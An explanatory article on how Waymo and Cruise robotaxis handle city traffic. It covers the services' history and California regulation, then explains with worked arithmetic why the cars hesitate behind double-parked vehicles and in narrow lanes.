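# Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in city traffic: where they get stuck or hold back, and why

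## What are the Waymo and Cruise services, and how does a robotaxi decide what to do?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver on board. Riders call one with a phone app. Waymo and Cruise ran the first large robotaxi services in American cities. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still operates. Cruise belonged to the carmaker General Motors, which gave up the business in December 2024. Waymo opened its first driverless service around Phoenix, Arizona, but San Francisco was where both companies' cars drove in dense city traffic at the same time.

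### The two services in dates

- 2009: Google starts the self-driving car project that later becomes Waymo.
- 2020: Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.
- June 2021: The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger transport companies, gives Cruise the state's first permit to carry passengers with no safety driver. Cruise may not charge them.
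- June 2022: Cruise receives the first permit for paid driverless rides.
- November 2022: Waymo receives its own permit for unpaid driverless rides.
- August 2023: The CPUC votes to let both companies sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.
- October 2023: The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car drags a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.
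- December 2024: General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxi work.
- Late 2025: Waymo begins to offer rides on freeways, the high-speed roads with ramps and no junctions.

Driverless mileage lagged well behind the permits. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), driverless passenger cars in the state together averaged fewer than 10,000 miles per three-month reporting period until late 2022. The total passed 138,000 miles in the period starting that December, 672,000 in the summer of 2023 and one million in the autumn. It passed two million in the spring of 2024, after Cruise's driverless cars had left California's roads.

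### Waymo's size in autumn 2026

The newest figure for Waymo's fleet comes from a safety filing. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that two recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently every car Waymo runs. The fleet had nearly 4,000 cars in August, up from about 700 in early 2025, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Waymo does not publish a breakdown by city, but Bloomberg's estimates, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, were more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a hundred or fewer in each of several newer cities.

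Sources disagree on how many cities Waymo operates in. When it opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Waymo gave its total as 14. In November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, while *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) gave 15 cities. The sources probably differ over when a place starts to count (the first empty car, the first invited rider or the first day open to everyone) and over which neighbouring cities form one area.

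Waymo provides more than half a million paid trips a week, a company spokesperson told reporters in mid-November. That is about the same as in March 2026, when InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000, up from 250,000 in April 2025. But Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

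Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from CPUC data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, roughly two thirds of its national business. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in the state that quarter. A robotaxi holding up traffic may therefore have nobody inside to explain the delay or press a button for help.

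### One decision, step by step

Waymo describes how its software works in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Both are the company's own account of its product, and they explain the order of the steps more clearly than what happens when a step goes wrong. To illustrate the order, suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way street lined with parked cars.

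The car senses the street with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape and position of the cyclist and each parked car. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, for example on traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures how fast things are moving and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust, which can block a camera's view.

The car also carries a detailed map, prepared in advance, of the streets it serves. Waymo uses this map as one more input alongside the sensors. Because the map records how the street normally is, the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The car has to work out on the spot anything the map doesn't show, such as the cyclist or a van that pulled up a minute ago.

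Next, the software identifies objects from the raw sensor data. A model that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder combines lidar, camera and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with their attributes, along with "embeddings", strings of numbers that carry further information in a form only the later stages can use. Alongside it, a slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, uses the camera images to interpret unusual scenes. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lanes may be physically clear but it is sensible to turn round or take another street. The company says such models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so this one contributes hints but does not steer.

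Next, a component called the world decoder takes the output of both models and estimates what other road users will do. The cyclist may keep a straight line or swing out to avoid an opening car door. The decoder also generates possible trajectories for the car, which are paths that specify where it would be at each moment over the next stretch of road. In the example, these might include staying behind the bicycle and moving out to overtake. In a 2026 conference presentation, Waymo listed both driving actions and predictions of other road users as outputs of this decoder. Combining them makes sense because whether there is room to pass depends on what the cyclist does, and the cyclist may react to a car that starts to pass.

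In the last step, a separate onboard system called the validation layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The layer, which Waymo calls "a hard backstop", blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Neither post describes what the car does after the layer rejects a path. Presumably it falls back on something more cautious, and slows or waits if nothing better passes the check. If so, a robotaxi can sit still in traffic even when all its software is working as intended, because its recognition may be correct and its predictions reasonable but no path forward may pass the check.

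Cruise's cars, converted Chevrolet Bolts, used the same broad recipe of cameras, lidar, radar and a detailed map.

### Learned models and hand-written rules

Engineers can write rules for how a car behaves, such as a minimum gap to leave beside a bicycle, or they can train a model on many examples so that it learns how much room drivers give. Waymo has moved a long way towards training models. In its early years it used many specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing green lights. In a 2026 post, Waymo called the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. It now uses a few large models and argues that they should learn what matters in a scene from data rather than rely on "brittle human priors".

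Accounts differ on how far the change has gone. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model (a large, general-purpose learned model) now controls Waymo's commercial cars, and that Waymo trains it "end to end", as Tesla and Wayve train theirs. End-to-end training uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust every earlier stage too, so that recognition, prediction and planning improve together. Waymo stresses its differences from its rivals. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale.

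The two descriptions are consistent. A pure end-to-end system turns raw sensor data into steering commands without intermediate results that an engineer can read. Waymo trains its stages jointly but also makes the model produce readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, which the validation layer needs for its checks. Axios noted that the argument also suits Waymo commercially, since a demand for extra safeguards favours the company with the longest record.

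Explicit limits therefore remain mainly in the last step, as constraints that the validation layer applies. Even there, written limits and learned behavior aren't cleanly separated, because Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too. These posts don't show how much of a given hesitation comes from a written limit and how much from behavior the model learned in training.

The cars' driving habits can be traced to their training. Waymo trains the driving model partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalising it for how it drives in simulation. Another model, the Critic, reviews the fleet's real driving and flags poor behaviour, such as unsafe moves, traffic violations, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. Engineers use the flagged cases to produce better alternatives, retrain the model on them, test the new version in simulation and send it out to the cars. This process can spread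 a fix, or a fault, to thousands of vehicles.

### Operating limits, remote help and fallback stops

Three terms from the industry and its regulators recur throughout the subject.

An operational design domain is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather in which an automated car is designed and permitted to drive itself. For example, Cruise's 2022 permit for paid rides covered only some San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. A domain can shrink, as Waymo's did on 11 November 2026, when the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways and the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

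In remote assistance, company staff at a distance answer queries sent by a car or suggest a path while the car's own software keeps driving. It differs from remote driving, in which a person would steer from afar. Critics sometimes blur the two. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that Waymo hands control to a remote operator in hard cases.

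A minimal risk condition is the low-risk state, usually a stop, that an automated car enters when it cannot continue driving. California's regulations cover two triggers, a failure of the driving system and a human driver's failure to take over when asked, but only the first can apply to a car with nobody at the wheel. The term describes the aim of the manoeuvre, and a car that stops in the middle of a traffic lane can still seriously disrupt the traffic behind it.

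### Who regulates what

In California, two state agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV decides whether an automated car may drive on public roads, first for testing and then for commercial use, and it can restrict or withdraw that permission. It used this power to impose the freeway ban. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problems behind it, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

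The CPUC decides whether a company may carry passengers, and a company must hold the DMV's permit before it can apply. The commission runs a pilot programme, created in 2018, for free rides and a deployment programme, created in 2020, for paid service. Each has one permit for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without. Companies must also follow rules on insurance, inspections and drug and alcohol testing, and submit data every quarter. The area a company may serve can be much larger than the area it does serve. After the commission approved an expansion in August 2026, Waymo's filings covered 18 counties, up from five, and Hubbard read the new figure as a statement of intent.

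At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicles and their software but does not issue taxi permits. It collects crash reports from operators of automated cars and handles recalls, the notices that a manufacturer files when it finds a safety defect. The remedy for a robotaxi is normally a software update, which doesn't require a garage visit. In July 2026, for example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) recorded that Waymo's cars might "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". The agency has also begun work on federal safety standards for driverless cars.

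Cities have little formal say over robotaxis. San Francisco cannot grant or refuse a robotaxi permit, though it has had more of these cars than any other city. Its transport agencies filed comments with the CPUC in 2023 with the same standing as Waymo, Cruise and the taxi drivers' alliance. In the summer of 2026 its mayor, Daniel Lurie, was still writing to the state to ask for rules on how driverless cars should operate during major events and emergencies.

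The CPUC opened that 2023 proceeding after robotaxis blocked traffic, delayed public transport and got in the way of emergency crews. Until its November 2024 decision, neither of its programmes required operators to report in detail on cars that stopped when they should have been moving. By then, Cruise's driverless cars had been off San Francisco's streets for a year.

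## Why is a double-parked vehicle hard for a robotaxi to pass?

A double-parked vehicle blocks a traffic lane, usually beside a row of parked cars, so the traffic behind it must wait or go round. On a street with one lane each way, going round means driving on the wrong side of the road for several seconds. Human drivers do this without much thought, but a robotaxi's software has to determine that the vehicle ahead is not about to move, check whether the car may cross the centre line, get a clear view of the road beyond, and find a long enough gap in oncoming traffic. Then it has to go, keep waiting or request help from a person. If it has trouble with any of these steps, the car stays where it is and traffic builds up behind it.

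### How common double parking is

Nobody seems to have counted San Francisco's double-parked vehicles, so the nearest substitute is parking tickets. Officers wrote 24,263 for double parking in 2013 and 22,072 in 2014, or about 60 a day, according to SFBay's *Supe steamed over ‘culture’ of double-parking*. The city's transport agency blamed the fall on a staff shortage, so the totals partly reflect how many officers were out. They also leave out vehicles that officers chose not to ticket. The agency's enforcement director told a 2013 hearing that a ticket was often "kind of a last resort" and promised to keep sparing churchgoers who double-park on Sundays, according to Streetsblog SF's *Wiener to SFMTA* (2015). The City of San Francisco's *Parking Citations & Fines*, a file of tickets that the city updates daily, would give a newer total with the same gaps. New York has no exact count either,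 so *A Data-Driven and Integrated Evaluation of Area-wide Impacts of Double Parking* (2020) estimated the number before simulating the effect on traffic.

Cruise put the odds of meeting a double-parked car in downtown San Francisco at 24 to 1 compared with the suburbs, according to VentureBeat's *Here’s how Cruise’s autonomous cars navigate double parked cars*.

Human drivers lose little time to double-parked vehicles when they can get past them. Buses lose about eight seconds on each block of Mission Street with at least one double-parked vehicle, according to a study cited by a city traffic engineer and reported in Streetsblog SF's *The Sorry State of Double Parking Enforcement on SF Streets* (2013).

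### Parked or queuing?

From behind, a van waiting at a red light looks much like one double-parked while its driver delivers a parcel. The robotaxi's software has to infer why the van has stopped.

The fullest public descriptions of those clues come from Cruise and its parent, General Motors. Cruise engineers Rachel Zucker and Shiva Ghose wrote a post on the subject in 2019, which VentureBeat summarised. *Systems and methods for maneuvering around obstacles in autonomous vehicles* (Gao, Gao and Bhattacharya, 2019), a patent that General Motors filed in 2017, describes the problem and the whole manoeuvre in unusual detail, though it doesn't prove that any car drove that way. Most of the clues below appear in one or both accounts.

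- Flashing hazard lights point to a parked vehicle. Lit brake lights usually mean that somebody has a foot on the pedal and may be about to move. Plenty of drivers double-park with no lights on at all.
- Empty road in front of the vehicle is strong evidence, because a queue has to be waiting for something. Unfortunately a tall van hides that stretch of road from the car behind it.
- Queues build back from a junction, so a vehicle standing far from one is more likely to have parked. The gap between the vehicle and the edge of the road helps too.
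- Delivery trucks double-park often. So do other drivers where kerb space is scarce.
- An empty driver's seat suggests that nobody is about to drive off, if the cameras can see it. An open rear door suggests the same.

In Popular Science's *Everything self-driving cars calculate before changing lanes*, engineers at the start-up drive.ai said their software could also use traffic lights to work out that a car stopped at a green light might have stalled.

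Cruise's software also considered how long a vehicle had stood still, according to Edelstein's *How GM's Cruise self-driving cars navigate around double-parked vehicles*. Cruise combined the clues in a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The network's prediction could therefore become more certain over time, while a model given one camera frame would have to make its prediction from that frame alone.

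Newer models still have trouble inferring why a vehicle has stopped. *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes some failures of a system that forecasts how nearby vehicles will move. In one, a bus has stopped to let passengers board, and in another, a vehicle goes from a full stop straight into overtaking. The system did not fully work out why the vehicle had slowed or pulled over, and defaulted to predicting ordinary forward driving. When a vehicle has been standing still, its recent movement is the same whatever its driver intends, so a forecaster has very little information to use.

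### Two opposite mistakes

If the software mistakes a parked van for one queuing in traffic, the robotaxi waits behind a vehicle that isn't going to move. If it makes the opposite mistake, which Gao and colleagues call a false positive, the robotaxi pulls out to pass a vehicle that is only queuing. It may then end up on the wrong side of the road beside a line of cars, with oncoming traffic ahead and no space to get back in. Gao and colleagues also warn against trying to pass a long string of vehicles. Something similar happened on a freeway in November 2026, when a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside traffic that police were holding back while they cleared debris, Potter reported in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

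Pulling out around a vehicle that hasn't parked is worse than waiting behind one that has, and this alone makes a careful robotaxi slow to act. If it is 20 times as bad, the robotaxi should pull out only when the odds that the vehicle has parked reach 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Suppose a stopped vehicle is equally likely to be parked or queuing. A queuing vehicle has a 30% chance of moving in any ten seconds, while a parked one never moves. Each ten seconds of stillness then multiplies the odds that the vehicle is parked by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 84 seconds. If the vehicle has its hazard lights on, and parked vehicles show them five times as often as queuing ones, the odds start at 5 to 1 and the wait drops to about 39 seconds. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any car that gathers evidence this way. Even when its software is working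 correctly, the car can wait over a minute behind a van without hazard lights, while drivers behind it who can see the delivery lose patience.

### Whether the car may cross the centre line

The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21460* (2024) bars drivers from going left of double solid yellow lines, with no exception for passing a double-parked vehicle. The only exceptions are left turns at a junction or into or out of a driveway or private road, lawful U-turns, and off-centre lanes set up by official signs. The section also forbids crossing double solid white lines. Where one of the two yellow lines is broken, drivers on the broken side may cross to overtake.

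The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* allows drivers to cross double yellow lines when construction or other signs direct them to because their side of the road is closed or blocked. A double-parked delivery vehicle has no such sign. In ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP*, Brian Pennings of the California Highway Patrol confirmed that drivers may not cross a solid double yellow line to pass a vehicle going the same way. So on a street with these markings, crossing the line to pass a double-parked vehicle, as any taxi driver would, breaks the letter of the law.

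In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, uses a double-parked vehicle as an example of how road rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. He said a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it, and Waymo's cars will now do the same.

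Ludwick's answer is relevant to the validation layer, which blocks paths that break traffic law. If that layer never allowed the car to cross a double line, the car would wait even when the other lane was empty. Presumably it now allows crossing in some circumstances, but Ludwick didn't say what those are, such as how long the car has to wait first.

### How much clear road the manoeuvre needs

If a robotaxi stops 7 m behind a 6 m van on a street with one lane each way, it must travel about 21 m to pass. That is 13 m to reach the front of the van, 5 m for its own length to clear it, and about 3 m to return to its lane.

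Starting from rest and accelerating at a gentle 1.5 m/s², the robotaxi takes √(2 × 21 / 1.5), or about 5.3 seconds, to cover 21 m. An oncoming car at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) travels about 59 m in that time, and a two-second safety margin adds 22 m. With the 21 m the robotaxi moves towards the other car, the total is 102 m. The robotaxi therefore needs about 100 m of clear road from its starting point, and has to be able to see all of it.

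Small changes to the situation alter the answer a good deal.

| Situation | Time to pass | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|
| The example as described | 5.3 s | 102 m |
| Robotaxi pulls away harder, at 2.5 m/s² | 4.1 s | 89 m |
| A second van adds 8 m | 6.2 s | 121 m |
| Robotaxi stays below 10 mph while passing | 6.2 s | 113 m |
| Oncoming car travels at 35 mph | 5.3 s | 135 m |

Robotaxis have good reason to stay below 10 mph when passing double-parked vehicles, because people get out of them. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) mentions double-parked vehicles in San Francisco "whose riders can hop out at any second". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that double-parked vehicles, especially delivery trucks, were more common in San Francisco and Phoenix than in suburban Chandler, where Waymo had tested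 earlier. Waymo therefore added test scenarios with pedestrians emerging from behind these vehicles, including one who jumps from the back of a box truck into the car's path. Passing slowly reduces the risk of hitting such a pedestrian but keeps the car on the wrong side of the road for longer.

### When the van hides half the road

Suppose the robotaxi can see only 50 m of the oncoming lane past the van. A car could be just out of sight at 51 m. If the robotaxi set off, the two would meet about 3.7 seconds later, with the robotaxi roughly halfway through its manoeuvre and level with the van. An alert oncoming driver could probably stop in about 35 m. The robotaxi would have to stop as well, leaving the two cars nose to nose beside the van.

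Accelerating harder doesn't solve this. With 50 m of clear road and no safety margin, the robotaxi would have to cover its 21 m in 2.6 seconds, which takes an acceleration of about 6 m/s², four times the figure in the example. With the two-second margin, it would have 0.6 seconds, too little for any car. So it must wait or find a better view.

A robotaxi behind a double-parked van can see much farther down the oncoming lane by shifting slightly to the left. Its line of sight runs from the roof sensor past the van's rear left corner into the oncoming lane. By similar triangles, the visible distance is *d* × *b* / *a*, where *d* is the distance forward to the corner, and *a* and *b* are how far the corner and the middle of the oncoming lane, respectively, lie to the left of the sensor. With *d* at 10 m, *a* at 0.6 m and *b* at 3 m, the car sees 50 m. If it shifts 35 cm to the left, *a* falls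 to 0.25 m and *b* to 2.65 m, and the car sees 106 m, which is enough to pass.

How far back the robotaxi stops also affects how much of the oncoming lane it can see. If it stops 2 m behind the van instead of 7 m, the sensor is 5 m from the corner and sees 25 m of the lane. Stopping further back improves the view but lengthens the manoeuvre. At 12 m behind the van, the car would see 75 m and need about 114 m.

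Gao and colleagues call their version of this move "peek and clear". The car puts its front left corner just over the centre line and turns slightly, leaving enough of the other lane free for oncoming traffic to get by. It can do this in small steps, checking the view after each one, as a human driver creeps forward to look. According to the patent, a camera or lidar on the roof may have a view over a parked saloon car while radar at the front detects only its boot. A box truck blocks both. On a road with a double centre line, the car has to cross it even to peek.

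The software also has to know how long the obstacle is, which is hard to judge from directly behind. In the patent, the car first assumes the longest vehicle it would normally expect. It then refines that estimate by measuring between the near and far edges with lidar or radar, or by recognising the type of vehicle and looking up its usual dimensions. Until it has a good measurement, the car plans for a longer vehicle than the one in front of it, so it needs a larger gap.

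### Finding a gap, then committing to it

On a quiet street, the 100 m is clear almost at once. On a busy one, the robotaxi has to wait for a long enough gap between oncoming cars. At 25 mph, 102 m corresponds to a gap of about 9.2 seconds. If oncoming cars arrive at random, traffic theory gives the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds as (e^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*, where *q* is the number of cars per second. The average wait is about 7 seconds at 400 oncoming cars an hour, 21 seconds at 800, and 52 seconds at 1,200.

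With 800 oncoming cars an hour, raising the safety margin from two seconds to four lengthens the average wait from 21 seconds to 38. A human who pulls away at 2.5 m/s² and accepts a one-second margin would wait about 10 seconds. These figures are rough because traffic lights release real traffic in bunches, but a modest difference in caution can cause a long delay for everybody behind.

People also shorten the wait by negotiating. An oncoming driver slows, flashes the headlights or waves, and the driver behind the van goes. This is harder for two robotaxis facing each other. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymo cars are stuck behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, has stopped while apparently trying to pass the same van, and a fourth is stuck behind it. Ahmed Banafa, a professor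 at San Jose State University, told Zhou that humans resolve these situations with eye contact and body language, whereas automated cars rely on rigid rules. His description of the rules is probably out of date, since much of Waymo's driving now comes from learned models, but his point about the missing signals is stronger.

The van may start to move after the robotaxi has begun to pass it. Under the patent, if the robotaxi has gone far enough that finishing is the better choice, it counts as committed and completes the pass, speeding up if necessary. Otherwise it returns to its lane. This decision depends on both vehicles' speeds and positions, the van's length, the weather and the oncoming traffic. The robotaxi may still treat a mail truck that creeps from door to door as something to pass, even though the truck moves now and then.

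Cruise used model predictive control for the driving itself. The software repeatedly predicts the results of different actions using a model of the car and its surroundings, takes the best next step, and recalculates. This suits a pass that may have to change halfway through, but it still depends on accurate forecasts, including whether the van will stay put.

If the lane doesn't clear, the patent's basic method is to keep watching, with no time limit. Alternatively, the car can call a remote operator, who decides whether it should go round or draws it a new path.

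### Teaching a car to go round

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a neural network to imitate human drivers, using about 60 days' worth of driving data. The network received a simplified overhead drawing of the street, with vehicles as boxes, and produced a path for the car to follow. When trained by imitation alone, the network sometimes got stuck behind a car parked at the side of a narrow street, or hit it, although there was room to pass.

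The paper describes two problems that are relevant to getting stuck. A network trained to copy human drivers makes small errors, which carry the car into positions that no human in the training data was ever in, so it has no example to follow. The network can also learn a shortcut, which is to continue whatever the car has just been doing. For example, it may brake for a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. The same habit would tend to keep a stationary car stationary. To counter this habit, the researchers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

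The researchers also altered recorded drives by shifting the car by up to half a metre and turning it, then fitted a path that brought it back. Some of the altered drives ended in collisions or off the road, and penalties during training taught the network to avoid both. In a randomly chosen half of the examples, the final version switched off the instruction to copy the human driver, so the network learned only from the penalties.

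The test used a simulated two-way street with a car parked on the right, at four locations and five starting speeds, for 20 runs per version of the network. The earlier versions all hit the parked car about half the time, and the version that relied on imitation also got stuck in some runs. The final version hit it in 10% of runs and otherwise steered around it and returned to its lane. Some runs started so fast that no driver could have avoided the car, so the 10% isn't an absolute measure of the network's skill.

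Bansal and colleagues reported that the network still occasionally got stuck when edging round things at low speed. In a separate test behind a slow-moving car, it was too aggressive in two of 20 runs and grazed the left edge of the road while trying to pass. Its view extended only 64 m ahead, less than two thirds of the clear road in the worked example. The network drove a real car in trials, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

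In the paper, the version trained on imitation alone predicted human drivers' recorded paths more accurately than the final version did, but it drove much worse. A close match with recorded driving is therefore weak evidence that a car will get around a double-parked van.

Seven years later, Waymo still treated the manoeuvre as a hard case. *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's dataset of rare and difficult driving situations, includes getting round blocked vehicles in the car's own lane, overtaking on narrow single-lane roads, and meeting vehicles with a door open on these roads. People review and choose among a range of possible paths for each scene, so the path the human driver took need not be the only right answer. This makes sense here because waiting five seconds and going at once may both be good driving.

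Other research points to a shortage of training examples. *SAH-Drive* (2025) combines a rule-based planner with one that learned from data. In simulation, the rule-based planner stays in its lane behind an illegally parked car. The learned planner's proposals then score higher, so the system switches to that planner until the vehicle has passed the parked car. STR2, another learned planner, did very well on ordinary driving after its developers enlarged the model and its training data. But it was only slightly better than a rule-based planner on a test full of unusual situations, which *SAH-Drive* attributes to the small number of such situations in the training data.

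By early 2026, driving models had nearly solved this problem in simulation. *SteerVLA* (2026) tests a model that links images and language to driving actions on ten simulated routes where an illegally parked vehicle blocks the road. The model scored 100 out of 100, and an earlier model, Simlingo, had scored 96. But the blocking vehicle on those routes is always parked, so a car that drove around anything stationary might also do well. On a real street, a van's driver may also return while the robotaxi is passing.

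### How far the problem has eased

Robotaxis have been passing double-parked vehicles for years. In September 2022, a reporter's Cruise car steered around vehicles stopped in the street with their hazard lights blinking, according to The New York Times' *Stuck on the Streets of San Francisco in a Driverless Car* (2022). Flashing lights make such vehicles easier to handle, and one evening's ride is weak evidence of how often the cars failed.

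Jennifer Jeffries, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that she had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars since May 2024. On one trip her car got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Until some time in 2025 she avoided taking a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough. By December that year she was happy to take one there, and thought they manoeuvred at least as well as Uber drivers. She said the cars now go round other vehicles and pass closer to them than a person would. This is one rider's impression, but it fits with Waymo's decision to make its cars more assertive, which Ludwick said was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

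Robotaxis still get stuck behind double-parked vehicles, sometimes in large numbers. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a driver's video, posted in mid-November 2026, of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. According to Herger, the van had parked in the second lane and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing. If he is right, the cars cross double lines, as Ludwick described a year earlier, only in some situations. But the first car may instead have misjudged the van or never found a gap.

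Whatever held the first car, the cars behind it faced a different problem, because each was behind a vehicle that really was queuing. Once the line had grown to 23, the last car would have had to overtake about 150 m of standing traffic to get past the van.

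## How do robotaxis behave near lane edges and kerbs?

To pass a double-parked van, a robotaxi also has to choose how much room to leave beside it, as it does with parked cars, cyclists and kerbs on every block. Engineers call this sideways gap lateral clearance. If the gap is too small, the robotaxi scrapes something, but city lanes are narrow, so too large a gap leaves it without enough road on the other side and it has to crawl, straddle the line or stop.

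Neither Waymo nor Cruise is known to have published its clearance settings. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, came close to asking for Waymo's in June 2024, when its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) asked how Waymo defines the conditions in which a car may use an opposing lane or a bike lane that it should stay out of when its own lane is clear. Waymo's answer does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on arithmetic, crash filings and bystanders' videos.

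### Sharing out a narrow lane

Waymo's standard car has for years been the electric Jaguar I-PACE. It is 2.14 m wide with its mirrors out and 1.90 m without them, according to Automobile Dimension's *Jaguar I-PACE 2018 dimensions, boot space and interior photos*. Kelley Blue Book's *2019 Jaguar I-PACE Specs, Features & Options* lists the same width with mirrors, 84.2 inches.

City lanes are ordinarily 10 feet (3.05 m) wide. *Lane Width*, from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, advises against lanes wider than 11 feet because they may encourage speeding, and accepts 9 to 9.5 feet in select cases.

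In the middle of a 10-foot lane, the Jaguar has about 45 cm on each side. If cars are parked right at the lane's right-hand edge, a cautious planner would stay a metre away from them, because a car door can swing out by about that much. The Jaguar can't do that without its left mirror hanging 9 cm over the lane line, and its bodywork would be only 3 cm inside the line.

| Lane width | Gap on each side when centred | Gap on the left after leaving 1 m on the right |
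|---|---|---|
| 9 ft (2.74 m) | 30 cm | None: mirror 40 cm over the line |
| 10 ft (3.05 m) | 45 cm | None: mirror 9 cm over the line |
| 11 ft (3.35 m) | 61 cm | 21 cm |
| 12 ft (3.66 m) | 76 cm | 52 cm |

If the parked cars stand 25 cm inside their bays, the Jaguar fits in the 10-foot lane with 16 cm to spare. If two robotaxis meet on a street with parking on both sides, and each leaves a metre for doors, their mirrors would overlap by 18 cm, so one has to give way. Most human drivers pass half a metre from the doors and trust that nobody will open one.

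Path planners usually give each candidate path penalties for closeness to parked cars, closeness to the line, delay and sharp movements, then pick the path with the lowest total. In a simple version, the penalty is *A*/*r* for a gap of *r* to the parked cars on the right and *B*/*l* for a gap of *l* to the line on the left, and the two gaps must add up to the 91 cm that the Jaguar leaves free. The total is lowest when *r*/*l* = √(*A*/*B*). If *A* is four times *B*, the right gap is twice as wide as the left, at 61 cm and 30 cm. When a lorry approaches in the other lane, *B* rises and the car moves back to the right.

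A planner that treats clearances as preferences can always find a path, even if it isn't a comfortable one. But a car with two unbreakable rules, one to stay a metre from parked cars and the other to keep its mirrors inside the line, has no permitted path down a 10-foot lane and would stop on an open street. Waymo's validation layer, which blocks paths that break its limits, could cause such stops if engineers set the limits too wide, though they presumably set them well below the gap the car prefers. Waymo's driving model learns much of its behaviour in training, so it may contain no single number for that preferred gap.

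The car can also make up for a narrow gap by slowing down. If it takes half a second to react to an opening door and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it needs about 15 m to stop from 25 mph and less than 4 m from 10 mph. Slowing down delays anyone behind it, since a 150 m block takes 13 seconds at 25 mph and 34 seconds at 10 mph.

How the real cars balance these options is poorly documented. One frequent rider has the impression that Waymos now pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, but this is not a measurement.

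### Three Waymos in a dead end

On Saturday 6 December 2025, three apparently empty Waymos blocked a street in San Francisco's North Beach. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), a TikTok video showed two that seemed to have hit each other and a third, coming from the other direction, that had stopped. The street is a dead end, so residents couldn't drive out. One man had just left his garage when he found the third car in his way.

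Waymo told Zhou that two unoccupied cars had made "minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn on a congested street. Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* places the collision at Kearny and Vallejo streets and suggests that one car was turning round after finding no way out when the other hit it.

Such a turn is awkward for the Jaguar because its turning circle is 39.3 feet (12 m), according to Kelley Blue Book, while two 10-foot lanes between rows of parked cars provide only 6.1 m. The car therefore has to shuffle back and forth. It is 4.68 m long, which leaves 1.4 m when it stands straight across the street. If the software keeps 45 cm from the parked cars at each end, the car can move only about half a metre at a time. The real street may be wider or narrower than this, but InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!’* describes it as steep and narrow, and a second robotaxi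 was trying to turn there too.

Once the two cars had touched, any path for either car started inside whatever minimum gap the software enforces, which may be why neither backed off. Or the contact itself may have disabled them. According to InsideEVs, a Waymo that detects an abnormal force falls back to a minimal risk condition, and a field team may then have to fetch it.

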